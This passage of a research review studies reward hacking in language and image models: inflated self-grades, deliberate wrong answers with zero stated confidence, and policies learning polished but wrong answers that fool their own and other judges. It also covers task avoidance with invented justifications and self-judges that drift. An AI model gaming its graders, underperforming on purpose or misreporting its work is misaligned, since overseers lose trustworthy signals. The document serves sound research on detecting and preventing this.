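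A self-grade can be a report or a choice, and inflating it is input tampering only if the designers asked for a report. Africa and Ting asked the model for an assessment, so its grade was a report and inflating it counts as tampering. But they rewarded the model as if the grade were a choice, which made inflating it the best policy, and training pushes a model toward whatever is rewarded.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which a model answers a request and then writes a separate account of where the answer fell short. A judge rewards this confession only for honesty. Admitting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the answer, so the model has nothing to gain by hiding its failures.

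In one experiment, the model had to write sentences of exact lengths for a weak judge that counted badly. It learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words, and the judge became worse at noticing failures in the answers. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent during training. Barak and colleagues argue that an honest admission is easier to write than an elaborate lie, and easier for the judge to check than the original answer. They also found that models confess less reliably when they failed because they were confused. A model that grades itself has to grade those answers too, and when it doesn't know whether it is right, it can at best give a probability.

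### Rewarding the grade for being accurate

If there is an answer key, the training procedure can check the model's grade against it. Let $q$ be the model's stated chance of being right, and $z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to assess forecasts, is the squared difference $(q-z)^2$, and lower is better.

Take a model with a 20 percent chance of being right. If it reports 1, it loses nothing when it is right and a full point when it is wrong, for an average cost of 0.80. If it reports 0.2, the average cost is

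$$0.2 \times (0.2-1)^2 + 0.8 \times (0.2-0)^2 = 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16$$

In general, a model with a true chance $p$ of being right has an expected cost of

$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the first part depends on the grade, and it is zero when the model reports $q = p$. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules. Inflating the grade now lowers the model's reward, even though the model still writes the grade.

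The remaining part, $p(1-p)$, causes a new problem because it is zero both when the model is certain to be right and when it is certain to be wrong. A model can therefore write an answer it knows to be false, report a confidence of zero, and get a perfect Brier score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, and traces an explicit version of the assumption to 1956. The assumption holds for a weather forecaster, who can't make it rain, but not for a language model, which chooses the answer whose correctness it predicts. People can face the same incentive. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) give the example of a company that runs a prediction market on whether its product will launch successfully, which gives its staff a reason to sabotage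 the launch.

One remedy is to score the confidence after the answer is already fixed. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) does this with a logarithmic score for the model's confidence in an answer it gave earlier. Another is to reward the answer as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from a point for correctness:

$$R = z - (q-z)^2 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

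An honest grade still gives the highest expected reward, which is $p^2$ when the model has probability $p$ of being right. With a 20 percent chance of being right, trying gives an expected reward of 0.04, slightly more than the 0 for a deliberate mistake with zero confidence. The expected reward for trying grows as $p$ increases.

The balance between the two terms matters. Doubling the Brier penalty changes the honest expectation to $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever the model is more likely wrong than right, so it does better to fail on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested several such rewards on a model with 3 billion parameters. On a set of questions with some of the source paragraphs missing, accuracy came out as follows:

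| Reward | Deliberate errors pay when the chance of being right is | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | Below 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | Below about 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | Below 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

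With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if it gave up on the questions it was least likely to get right. Toward the end of training under such rewards, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But the same penalty barely changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems, while reducing it to almost zero on another.

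A model that fails on purpose and reports zero confidence has hacked its reward without tampering. The grade is truthful, the answer key is intact, and the reward function works as written. The designers chose a bad function and can fix the problem by choosing a better one. Tan and colleagues characterize the functions that avoid this problem. Higher confidence must raise the reward for right answers and lower it for wrong ones, an honest report must maximize the expected reward, and the expected reward for honesty must not fall as the chance of being right rises.

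### Results of training with calibration rewards

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with their combined reward and compared it with the same model trained on correctness alone. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gaps between each group's confidence and its accuracy. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the error was 0.37 with the correctness reward and 0.03 with the combined reward. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0 and 62.1 percent. In mathematics, the combined reward lowered the error from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no loss of accuracy.

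Rewarding a model for reporting its confidence accurately improved calibration much more than asking it to report carefully. When Damani and colleagues told the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip that reasoning.

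A low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful grades. A model that is right 60 percent of the time could report 0.6 for every answer and have no calibration error, but its grades wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward. Its calibration error fell, but it became no better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. The trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1 percent from an easier mathematics benchmark to a harder one, while its average confidence dropped by only 9.7 percent.

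Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the grades that models give before this training starts. In three models they tested, fewer than 5 percent of answers came with a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model writes, so a model that almost never writes 0.2 gets almost no chance to learn when 0.2 would be right.

Their remedy is supervised training before reinforcement learning, with targets that average the model's success rate on a question with the result of the attempt (1 or 0). If the model solves a question in 10 of 50 attempts, a successful attempt gets a target of 0.6 and a failed one gets 0.1. The training data contain the same number of answers for each target value, so the model practices giving low grades as often as high ones. This reduced the calibration error after reinforcement learning from 14.5 to 8.6 percent on mathematics, and from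 31.2 to 18.2 percent on other subjects.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model write one grade for its reasoning and another for its answer. When the answer is wrong, training penalizes confidence in both. When it is right, training penalizes any difference between the two grades. On subjects outside the training data, Qwen3-8B's calibration error was 0.48 after ordinary training, 0.22 with Damani and colleagues' reward and 0.17 with the two grades. But nothing outside the model checks the reasoning. A model that reached the right answer through bad logic could give itself a 1 for both without penalty, so the reasoning grade is another forecast of whether the answer is right.

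Lee and Lee also found that training for calibration can lower accuracy more than the theory suggests. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 59.5 percent in mathematics with ordinary training, 52.1 percent with Damani and colleagues' reward, and 56.7 percent with the two grades. The proof that the combined reward favors the best answer applies to models that have fully optimized that reward, which these models had not.

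### Grading without an answer key

Calibration rewards need an answer key for every training question, and anyone who has one could use it to reward the answers directly. The self-grade becomes valuable if it stays accurate on questions that nobody can check. Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.21 on six sets of questions unlike its training data, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before any reinforcement learning. This is an improvement, but the error is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. The tests also used questions with definite answers, so they offer little evidence about how well a model would grade its own essays.

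Mathematical proofs are an intermediate case, since they have no final number to look up but do have a standard of correctness. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that their model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found the flaws. They then rewarded the model for agreeing with the verifier. For a response in the right format, the reward is

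$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,\left(1-|s'-s|\right)m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the model's own score, and $m$ rates the model's written analysis of its proof. All three lie between 0 and 1. A model that claims full marks for a worthless proof earns nothing, while one that admits the proof is worthless can earn 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment can earn 1, so failing on purpose doesn't pay.

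This formula rewards the model for predicting the most likely grade rather than for giving a calibrated probability. If a proof has a 60 percent chance of full marks and a 40 percent chance of zero, the model maximizes its expected reward by claiming full marks. The check is also another model's judgment, so the self-grade can be no more reliable than the verifier.

Self-grades made accurate by such training can become inflated again if the reward changes. Suppose developers calibrate a model on mathematics and then use its grades as the reward for writing essays. A higher grade would again earn more reward regardless of the essay, and the dominance lemma would apply. Damani and colleagues used their model's grades without training on them. They sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, which was more accurate than a plain majority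 vote. Inflated grades would have made that vote less useful without earning the model any reward.

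## When the model's wrong answers convince its own judge

If the judge scores each answer in a fresh prompt, the policy can no longer write its own grade. It can raise its score only by writing answers the judge is more likely to accept. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou tested whether such answers were also better, using questions for which the experimenter had an answer key and the judge did not.

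### A rising pass rate with flat accuracy

Zhou trained models from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. The same model then scored each answer between 0 and 1 for correctness, and answers scoring 0.5 or more counted as accepted. Zhou used DPO to train the model to prefer an accepted answer to a rejected one for the same question. Zhou then checked the model's answers to 1,319 separate test questions against the answer key, which played no part in the training.

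For the model with 4 billion parameters, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6 to 93.8 percent, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9 to 20.2 percent. Anyone who saw only the judge's verdicts would have thought the model had nearly mastered the test. When Zhou continued training for five rounds, the acceptance rate stayed near 90 percent and accuracy did not clearly improve.

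An accuracy of 20 percent is very low for this model. Zhou kept it low on purpose by making the policy answer in a fixed format with its usual reasoning switched off, which produced many wrong answers without making the questions harder. With reasoning allowed, the models started with an accuracy of 76 to 88 percent, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only 8.6 to 12.5 percentage points, compared with 73.5 points for the 4-billion-parameter model without reasoning. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model already answered correctly 89 percent of the time, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct.

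### Where the gap comes from

A short calculation explains why accuracy matters so much. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts (the false-positive rate), and $n$ the share of right answers that it rejects (the false-negative rate). The pass rate $p$ counts the right answers that the judge accepts and the wrong ones that it accepts:

$$p = a(1-n) + (1-a)f$$

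Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)f - a\,n \;\le\; 1-a$$

The gap between judged accuracy and true accuracy grows when the judge accepts wrong answers and shrinks when it rejects right ones. Since $f$, the fraction of wrong answers the judge accepts, can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong.

Of 1,000 answers from the 4-billion-parameter model before training, about 209 are right and 791 are wrong. The judge accepts 96.4 percent of the right ones (about 201) and 65.1 percent of the wrong ones (about 515). It therefore accepts 716 answers, 507 more than are right, so the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy is already 0.507. Training raised the gap to 0.735, close to 0.791, the maximum possible at the starting accuracy.

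The example also shows why training went wrong. More than two-thirds of the accepted answers were wrong before training began. If the training questions were similar, most of the answers that DPO trained the model to favor were also wrong, and often differed from the rejected answers only in looking better.

The gap can be small even when the judge is unreliable, if the policy gets few answers wrong. In a run with reasoning allowed, on a harder variant of the questions, the policy's accuracy was 83.6 percent and the gap after training was 8.6 points, but the judge still accepted 54 percent of the wrong answers. A capable model could therefore have the same problem on the questions it finds hardest.

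The problem also appears when the model's reasoning is switched on. Zhou had the smallest Qwen3 model write programs for 120 recent coding problems and judge them itself. Before any training, about 30 percent of the programs were correct, but the judge's pass rate was 27.5 points higher. When the model wrote 16 programs per problem and the judge chose among them, the judge's overestimate grew from 20 to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27 to 29 percent.

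### Whether the answers or the judge changed

A model that trains on its own verdicts also changes as a judge, so a higher pass rate could come from a more lenient judge. Zhou had the original, untrained judge score answers to a subset of 128 questions, written before and after training. It accepted 65 percent of the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers from before training and 89 percent of those from after, although the number of wrong answers had hardly changed. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 44 to 93 percent. The judge was the same both times, so the answers must have become more convincing.

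The wrong answers that passed the judge after training were neatly set out, but their arithmetic was wrong. They were shorter on average than the wrong answers that had passed before training, whereas answers grew longer in Yuan and colleagues' rounds.

Zhou also ran the training with an exact match to the answer key as the reward instead of the judge's verdict, keeping the data and algorithm the same. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy moved by less than 1 point. When the judge's verdict was the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdict, not from DPO alone.

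Training doesn't always lead to wrong answers that convince the judge. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, as both policy and judge. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no change in accuracy. In the other two, it didn't rise. The runs differed only in their random seed, so chance seems to affect whether the policy learns to give answers that the judge overrates.

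Self-judging can work well, depending on the judge's prompt. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on verdicts from a fixed copy of itself. One task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model improved by about 20 percent with the most explicit of four judging prompts, as much as it did when a program checked its answers. With the other three, it learned to fool the judge, and its real performance suffered.

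Countdown suits a self-judge because checking a proposed solution takes little arithmetic, while finding one can take a long search. Simonds and colleagues also showed the judge only the final solution, so the policy couldn't sway it with persuasive commentary. In a separate test on integration problems, the judge accepted about 10 percent of incorrect solutions at first, but the policy still improved. An imperfect judge can therefore be good enough, as long as its errors are rare and hard for the policy to find.

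### How far the errors depend on shared weights

The convincing errors might have worked only on the model that produced them. To find out, Zhou had other models judge the 4-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers from before and after training:

| Judge | Relation to the policy | Accepted before | Accepted after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Same model | 65.1% | 90.6% | 25.5 points |
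| Qwen3-8B | Same family | 58.5% | 83.3% | 24.8 points |
| Qwen3-14B | Same family | 56.9% | 76.6% | 19.7 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | Different family | 76.4% | 91.8% | 15.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Different family | 48.0% | 56.8% | 8.8 points |

The policy had never trained against the last four judges, yet each of them accepted its wrong answers more often after training. On 117 questions, none of the Qwen, Gemma and Llama judges accepted the policy's answer before training, but all three accepted its answer afterward.

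Qwen3-8B, in the second row, is from the same family as the policy but has different weights, and its acceptance of wrong answers rose almost as much as the self-judge's. Acceptance rose less for judges from other families, though Gemma had less room for an increase because it was already so lenient. In this experiment, sharing a family with the policy seems to have mattered more than sharing its weights. These figures come from a single run, so small differences between rows mean little.

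Training against a separate judge produces the same kind of failure. Zhou trained a Qwen policy on a Llama judge's verdicts and still got a gap of about 40 points. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen policies against a range of frozen judges, several from other model families. The judge's acceptance rate on held-out questions rose in every combination for which Wang recorded it, while average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. In the worst case, the judge accepted essentially every answer by the end of training, while accuracy fell from 33 to 2 percent.

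One answer that fooled Wang's strongest judge contained an ordinary addition error. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy's answer was clearly written and correctly calculated that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but it added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

In a control, Wang used the answer key as the reward. This raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so that policy could have learned from a better signal. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with the key, so the judge can't be the only reason that policy failed to improve.

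Wrong answers that fool one judge don't always fool another. Wang gave a Llama judge some of the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. On a scale where 0 means the answers fooled it no more than usual and 1 means all of them did, answers that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36. Those that had fooled the weakest scored 0.05 and −0.18. Some errors may exploit a quirk of one weak judge, and those that fool a better judge are more likely to be convincing in general.

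Transfer to other judges also occurs in open-ended writing, where no answer key exists. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters against a separate, smaller Qwen judge that reasoned before scoring. The policy learned to earn high scores by avoiding the task and justifying doing so. The same outputs fooled two much larger OpenAI models. The researchers had trained the judge to imitate one of them, so some transfer to that model was likely. They had not trained it to imitate the other, GPT-4.1, which still rated the policy's creative writing above that of several leading models of the time.

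Exploitation therefore doesn't require shared weights. Sharing them may still make it somewhat easier, since a model tends to favor its own text and has the same gaps in knowledge when it answers and when it judges. None of these experiments varied weight sharing alone, so they don't show how much it contributes.

### Why a panel of judges shares the weakness

One defense is to accept an answer only if several judges all approve it. Zhou tried this with the Qwen, Gemma and Llama judges. Before training, the panel accepted 44 percent of the wrong answers. After training, it accepted an average of 65 percent across three runs. In the mildest run it accepted 55 percent, which was hardly better than the 57 percent the Llama judge accepted alone.

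A panel works well when its members make different mistakes. Suppose that half of all wrong answers are clumsy and half are polished, and that each of three judges accepts 20 percent of the clumsy ones and 90 percent of the polished ones. Each judge then accepts 55 percent of wrong answers overall. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept a wrong answer only $0.55^3$, or 17 percent, of the time. But they are all lenient toward the same answers, so the panel accepts

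$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2^3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^3) \approx 0.37$$

Training then makes this worse by turning clumsy errors into polished ones. Once all the wrong answers are polished, the panel accepts $0.9^3$, or 73 percent, of them, even though the judges haven't changed.

Zhou proved a general version of this. Let $s$ be how plausible a wrong answer looks, and suppose every judge is at least as likely to accept an answer when $s$ is higher. Then any voting rule in which an extra vote in favor never hurts an answer will accept more wrong answers as $s$ rises. Such rules include majority voting, unanimity and weighted averages. The proof doesn't cover a panel with a member that checks answers in some other way, because that member's verdict may not depend on $s$.

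Using the panel as the reward trained the policy to satisfy all three judges at once. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent. A fourth judge, Qwen3-14B, had no part in the reward, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 56 to 85 percent.

Judges make similar mistakes even on answers that nobody has optimized to fool them. A standard formula converts the average correlation $\rho$ between the errors of $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

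$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, made from five models with two prompts each. By the formula, these ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were right more than 90 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

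In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, even when Kohli used the correct answers to choose the weights.

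It is less clear which models to combine. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found little difference between using leading judges from one company and using leading judges from several. They also found that leading models had much less in common with smaller open ones, and that mixing the two gave the most independent evidence. But on one of the two datasets, the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models because the smaller judges made more mistakes of their own.

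### Judges that answer first

Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself before scoring the policy's answer. The judge still accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers the policy gave after training. Zhou then required the judge to commit to its own final answer in writing before comparing the two, and to accept the policy's answer only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2 percent, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer.

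Suppose that the judge works out its answer without being influenced by the policy's. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, and it can't do that more often than it makes mistakes at all:

$$f \le 1 - a_J$$

Here $a_J$ is the judge's accuracy at solving the problems. Zhou's judge solved 93 percent, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 7 percent. The measured rate was even lower because two solvers that both make mistakes often reach different wrong answers. Under the first instruction, the judge accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers, far above the bound, so it can't have been solving the problems independently.

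Some of the improvement may come from letting the judge reason at greater length. The ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens, and its output format put the score before the explanation. In the experiment with Gemma, the judge that answered first had reasoning switched on and could write 2,048 tokens. A fairer comparison would give both judges the same token limit.

Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well. When Zhou used this stricter version as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. But the policy's accuracy stayed roughly the same, so a reward that the policy can't fool doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

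The remedy also worked under unusually favorable conditions. The same Qwen3-4B model solved 93 percent of the problems as a judge but only about 20 percent as a policy, because Zhou had switched off the policy's reasoning. When a problem is too hard for a model, a judge that shares its weights will struggle too. A judge that solves 20 percent of the problems has a bound of 80 percent, which offers little protection, and it may well make the same mistakes as the policy. In Zhou's coding test, answering first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 59 to 64 for the smallest judge, which got most of the problems wrong.

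Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same limit with much stronger models. One Claude model wrote short programs, another judged them, and a search repeatedly kept the two best-scoring programs as the basis for the next batch. In two runs of a task to merge overlapping time intervals, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed hidden tests. The judge cited the faulty line as a reason for giving full marks. When the judge wrote its own solution first, no program both scored highly and failed the hidden tests.

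On a second task, reading durations from text, having the judge write its own solution first raised the number of overrated programs from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. The judge's own program accepted badly formed text, so programs with the same fault matched it. A smaller Claude model was misled less often by the faulty interval programs than the larger one, and it also solved that task more reliably. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, recommends having a judge solve a sample of the tasks first to see whether the method is safe to use. This test takes little effort but requires checked solutions for the sample.

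Answering first also requires a task where two good answers can be recognized as equivalent. Two correct solutions to the picture problem both end in 41, and two correct programs should pass the same tests, but two good letters of condolence may have almost no sentences in common. A judge that accepted only letters that matched its own would reject most of the good ones, and one that judged whether another letter was equally good would again be scoring how good it looked.

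Even a good reference can mislead a judge when a task has more than one good answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what judges saw while they looked for errors. A reference answer helped on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, showing the judge the original article made its complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary undid 82 percent of that gain. Zhou suggests that judges of open-ended work could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead of an answer, but has not tried it.

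### Exploitation or tampering

Zhou's result looks like exploitation, because the original judge accepted more wrong answers when only the answers had changed. Everitt and colleagues say a reward function may give some states more reward than it should, and that an agent can reach those states without tampering. An example is a neat solution with a wrong sum that the judge accepts.

There is a reasonable case, though, that this could count as input tampering. Before training, Zhou's judge accepted 96 percent of right answers and 65 percent of wrong ones, so its verdicts gave some indication of which answers were right. After training, the difference had shrunk from 31 percentage points to 6. Designers who use a judge that goes by appearances rely on right and wrong answers looking different. Training on the judge's verdicts removed most of that difference by selecting answers the judge accepted.

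The judge had the question and the working, which was all it needed to find the errors. Adding 5, 8 and 28 would have shown that 31 was wrong. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, by contrast, the reward function couldn't see behind the fake diamond on the lens. Liu and colleagues' policy came closer to that case than Zhou's did, because its outputs gave the judge invented reasons for not doing the task.

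A better evaluator helped in Zhou's experiment, even though the policy had no less control over its output than before. This supports the same classification, because by Africa and Ting's practical test a better evaluator shouldn't help against tampering. The answers misled the judge, but the training procedure selected them, whether or not the policy had any notion of a judge.

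## When training the policy changes the judge

Zhou could attribute the higher pass rate to the answers because the original judge had scored both the old and new ones. In self-rewarding training, the judge has usually changed too by the time it scores the later answers, so a higher self-assigned score can come from different answers, a different judge, or both.

### Splitting a rise in the self-score

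Let $J(p,e)$ be the average score that evaluator $e$ gives to policy $p$ on a fixed set of prompts. The model's self-score is $J(\text{old},\text{old})$ before training and $J(\text{new},\text{new})$ afterward. Anyone who has saved the old weights can also measure $J(\text{new},\text{old})$, the score the old judge gives to the new answers. The rise then splits exactly into two parts:

$$J(\text{new},\text{new}) - J(\text{old},\text{old}) = \underbrace{\left[J(\text{new},\text{old}) - J(\text{old},\text{old})\right]}_{\text{changed outputs}} + \underbrace{\left[J(\text{new},\text{new}) - J(\text{new},\text{old})\right]}_{\text{changed judge}}$$

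Suppose the self-score rises from 0.60 to 0.90, and the old judge gives the new answers 0.70. Then 0.10 of the 0.30 rise comes from changed outputs and 0.20 from a changed judge.

The 0.10 may still be exploitation, because an unchanged judge can give higher scores to answers that are no better. Zhou used a Qwen judge, which had played no part in the training, to score outputs from two of the Gemma runs where the pass rate rose. It accepted about 35 percent of the wrong answers before training and 62 to 64 percent afterward. In a run where Gemma's pass rate did not rise, the Qwen judge accepted slightly fewer wrong answers after training than before. An outside check, such as an answer key, is needed to tell how much of the 0.10 is real improvement and how much is exploitation.

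The split also depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the new judge gives the old answers 0.75. Changing the judge first adds 0.15, and changing the outputs then adds another 0.15, so the judge's share falls from 0.20 to 0.15. The two orders give different results because changing the judge raises scores more on the new answers than on the old ones. This difference means the judge's standard has moved toward whatever the policy now writes. Reporting all four averages avoids the need to choose an order. The Meta-Rewarding team measured the change in its judge on old answers, so its figures for rising leniency leave out any extra increase on new ones.

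### Image generators that score themselves

In the most direct experiment on a judge that changes with its policy, *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) trained an image generator, Scale-RAE, on its own scores. Like some other recent image generators, Scale-RAE can also answer questions about images, and it uses some of the same weights for both tasks. It has about 3.9 billion parameters, of which 1.5 billion are in its language model.

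For each prompt, the model generated 12 images. The language model then read each image in its internal numerical form, without turning it into pixels, and scored it by how strongly it would answer "yes" when asked whether the image matched the prompt. Training favored the images that scored above their group's average.

Chen and Pan varied the judge's weights and the type of judge. In some runs, the judge used the weights that training was changing, while in others it used the original weights. The judge was either "semantic" or "denoising". The denoising judge added noise to an image and measured how well the model could predict how to remove it, which reflects the model's confidence in the image more than whether the image matches the prompt. All four combinations trained the same parts of the generator and differed only in how they computed the reward. Each combination had five runs of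 2,000 steps.

| Judge | Weights used for judging | Change on GenEval (points) | Change on DPG-Bench (points) | Variety of images (1 = before training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Shared | −9.4 | −3.9 | 0.85 |
| Semantic | Frozen | −7.6 | −3.0 | 0.91 |
| Denoising | Shared | −0.2 | Not given | 0.56 |
| Denoising | Frozen | −0.3 | Not given | 0.60 |

GenEval and DPG-Bench test how well images match their prompts, and training used neither as a reward. With the semantic judge, the self-score rose while the images followed their prompts less closely, though they still looked normal. In one, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and in another a white truck became a van. Three human raters, who did not know which model had made each image, compared the trained models' images with the untrained model's. Leaving out ties, they said the untrained model followed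 the prompt better in 68 percent of comparisons with the frozen-judge model and 74 percent with the shared-judge model. They had no clear preference about how well the images were rendered.

The denoising runs went wrong in a different way. The images became much less varied but matched their prompts about as well as before, and sharing weights made almost no difference. So sharing weights doesn't damage a model's output in every judging task. But the denoising score barely rose in training, so these runs are weak evidence of what would happen if that score were optimized harder.

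### Why blocking the reward gradient does not stop drift

Chen and Pan's training algorithm treated every score as a constant, so no update rewarded the judge for being more generous. The shared judge still changed, because each update to the generator also moved the weights the judge used.

That change could have been harmless or even useful. To check, Chen and Pan prepared 300 prompts before training, each with one image that satisfied it and one that did not. They measured how often the judge gave the better image the higher score, where guessing would give 0.5. The frozen judge stayed at 0.812 throughout because neither its weights nor the test images changed. The shared judge fell to a median of 0.630, and all five runs ended between 0.610 and 0.669. It did worst, at 0.585, when the worse image nearly satisfied the prompt.

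The shared judge had lost some of its ability to tell good images from bad ones. If it had only raised every image's score by the same amount, it would have kept its 0.812, because the test depends only on which of two images scores higher.

Chen and Pan also calculated how far the self-score had moved from the average of three outside scorers, which other researchers had trained on human preferences. The gap was larger in all five shared runs than in any of the frozen runs, a result that would occur by chance once in 252 times. But the gap would also widen if the judge had become equally generous to every image, so the test on fixed images is better evidence that the judge had deteriorated.

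Most of the loss on GenEval came from exploitation alone. Runs with a frozen judge lost 7.6 points, and sharing the weights added only 1.8. The difference was larger on the outside scorers, whose average fell by 1.19 with a shared judge and 0.58 with a frozen one in a separate set of runs. The spread of scores on this scale is about 1 before training.

### A frozen judge can still lose touch

The frozen judge scored 0.812 on the fixed images at every checkpoint, but it became poor at ranking the images the policy was producing. The correlation between its ranking of current images and the outside scorers' ranking fell from 0.76 at the start of training to 0.18 at the end. Some of this drop could be statistical, since rankings agree less when most images have similar scores. But the benchmarks also fell, so the judge was clearly giving high scores to worse images.

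A fixed set of images can reveal a change in the judge, but it can't show whether an unchanged judge still works on the policy's latest output. Checking that requires a fresh sample of the output, scored independently of the judge.

Chen and Pan tried to keep the judge current by retraining it every 2,000 steps on the policy's latest images, using labels from the judge itself, and then freezing it again. Agreement with the outside scorers recovered after each update and then declined, and its peak fell from 0.50 after the first update to 0.19 after the fourth. The retraining data included the policy's new images, but the labels repeated the judge's own assessments of them.

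### Locking the judge and adding outside scores

Chen and Pan address drift and exploitation separately. They let the judge change with the policy for the first 250 steps, then lock its weights. After that, they replace the judge's score with one from the outside scorers on about one image in 16.

Locking removed 89 percent of the extra gap that weight sharing had caused between self-scores and outside scores. A judge that followed the policy slowly, as a running average, removed less than half. With the lock, the outside scorers' average still fell by 0.54, nearly as much as with a fully frozen judge. Combining the lock with outside scores for one image in 16 reduced the fall to 0.03. With a shared judge, the same proportion of outside scores left a fall of 0.59, so both the lock and the outside scores were needed.

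The full method makes two further changes. The judge also scores noisier versions of each image, and the procedure spends its outside scores where the judge seems to have drifted most. To find those images, it compares two scores for the same image, one from the current shared weights and one from the locked copy:

$$h = R(z,x;\psi_{\text{current}}) - R(z,x;\psi_{\text{locked}})$$

Here $R$ is the judge's score, $z$ the image, $x$ the prompt and $\psi$ the weights used for judging. $h$ is the changed-judge part of the split, measured on a single image. A large positive $h$ means the current judge rates the image much higher than the locked judge does. It doesn't show which judge is right, so the procedure sends the image to the outside scorers.

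| Source of the reward | GenEval, Scale-RAE | GenEval, Show-o2 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.5 | 73.0 |
| Locked judge only | 44.9 | 69.4 |
| Locked judge, outside scores on 1 image in 16 | 54.4 | 75.5 |
| Full method, outside scores on about 1 image in 16 | 60.2 | 79.2 |
| Outside scorers on every image | 51.5 | 74.3 |
| Separate vision-language model on every image | 56.0 | 76.8 |

Show-o2, a second generator with a different design, also got worse with only a locked judge and better with the repair, but Chen and Pan didn't repeat the comparison of shared and frozen judges on it.

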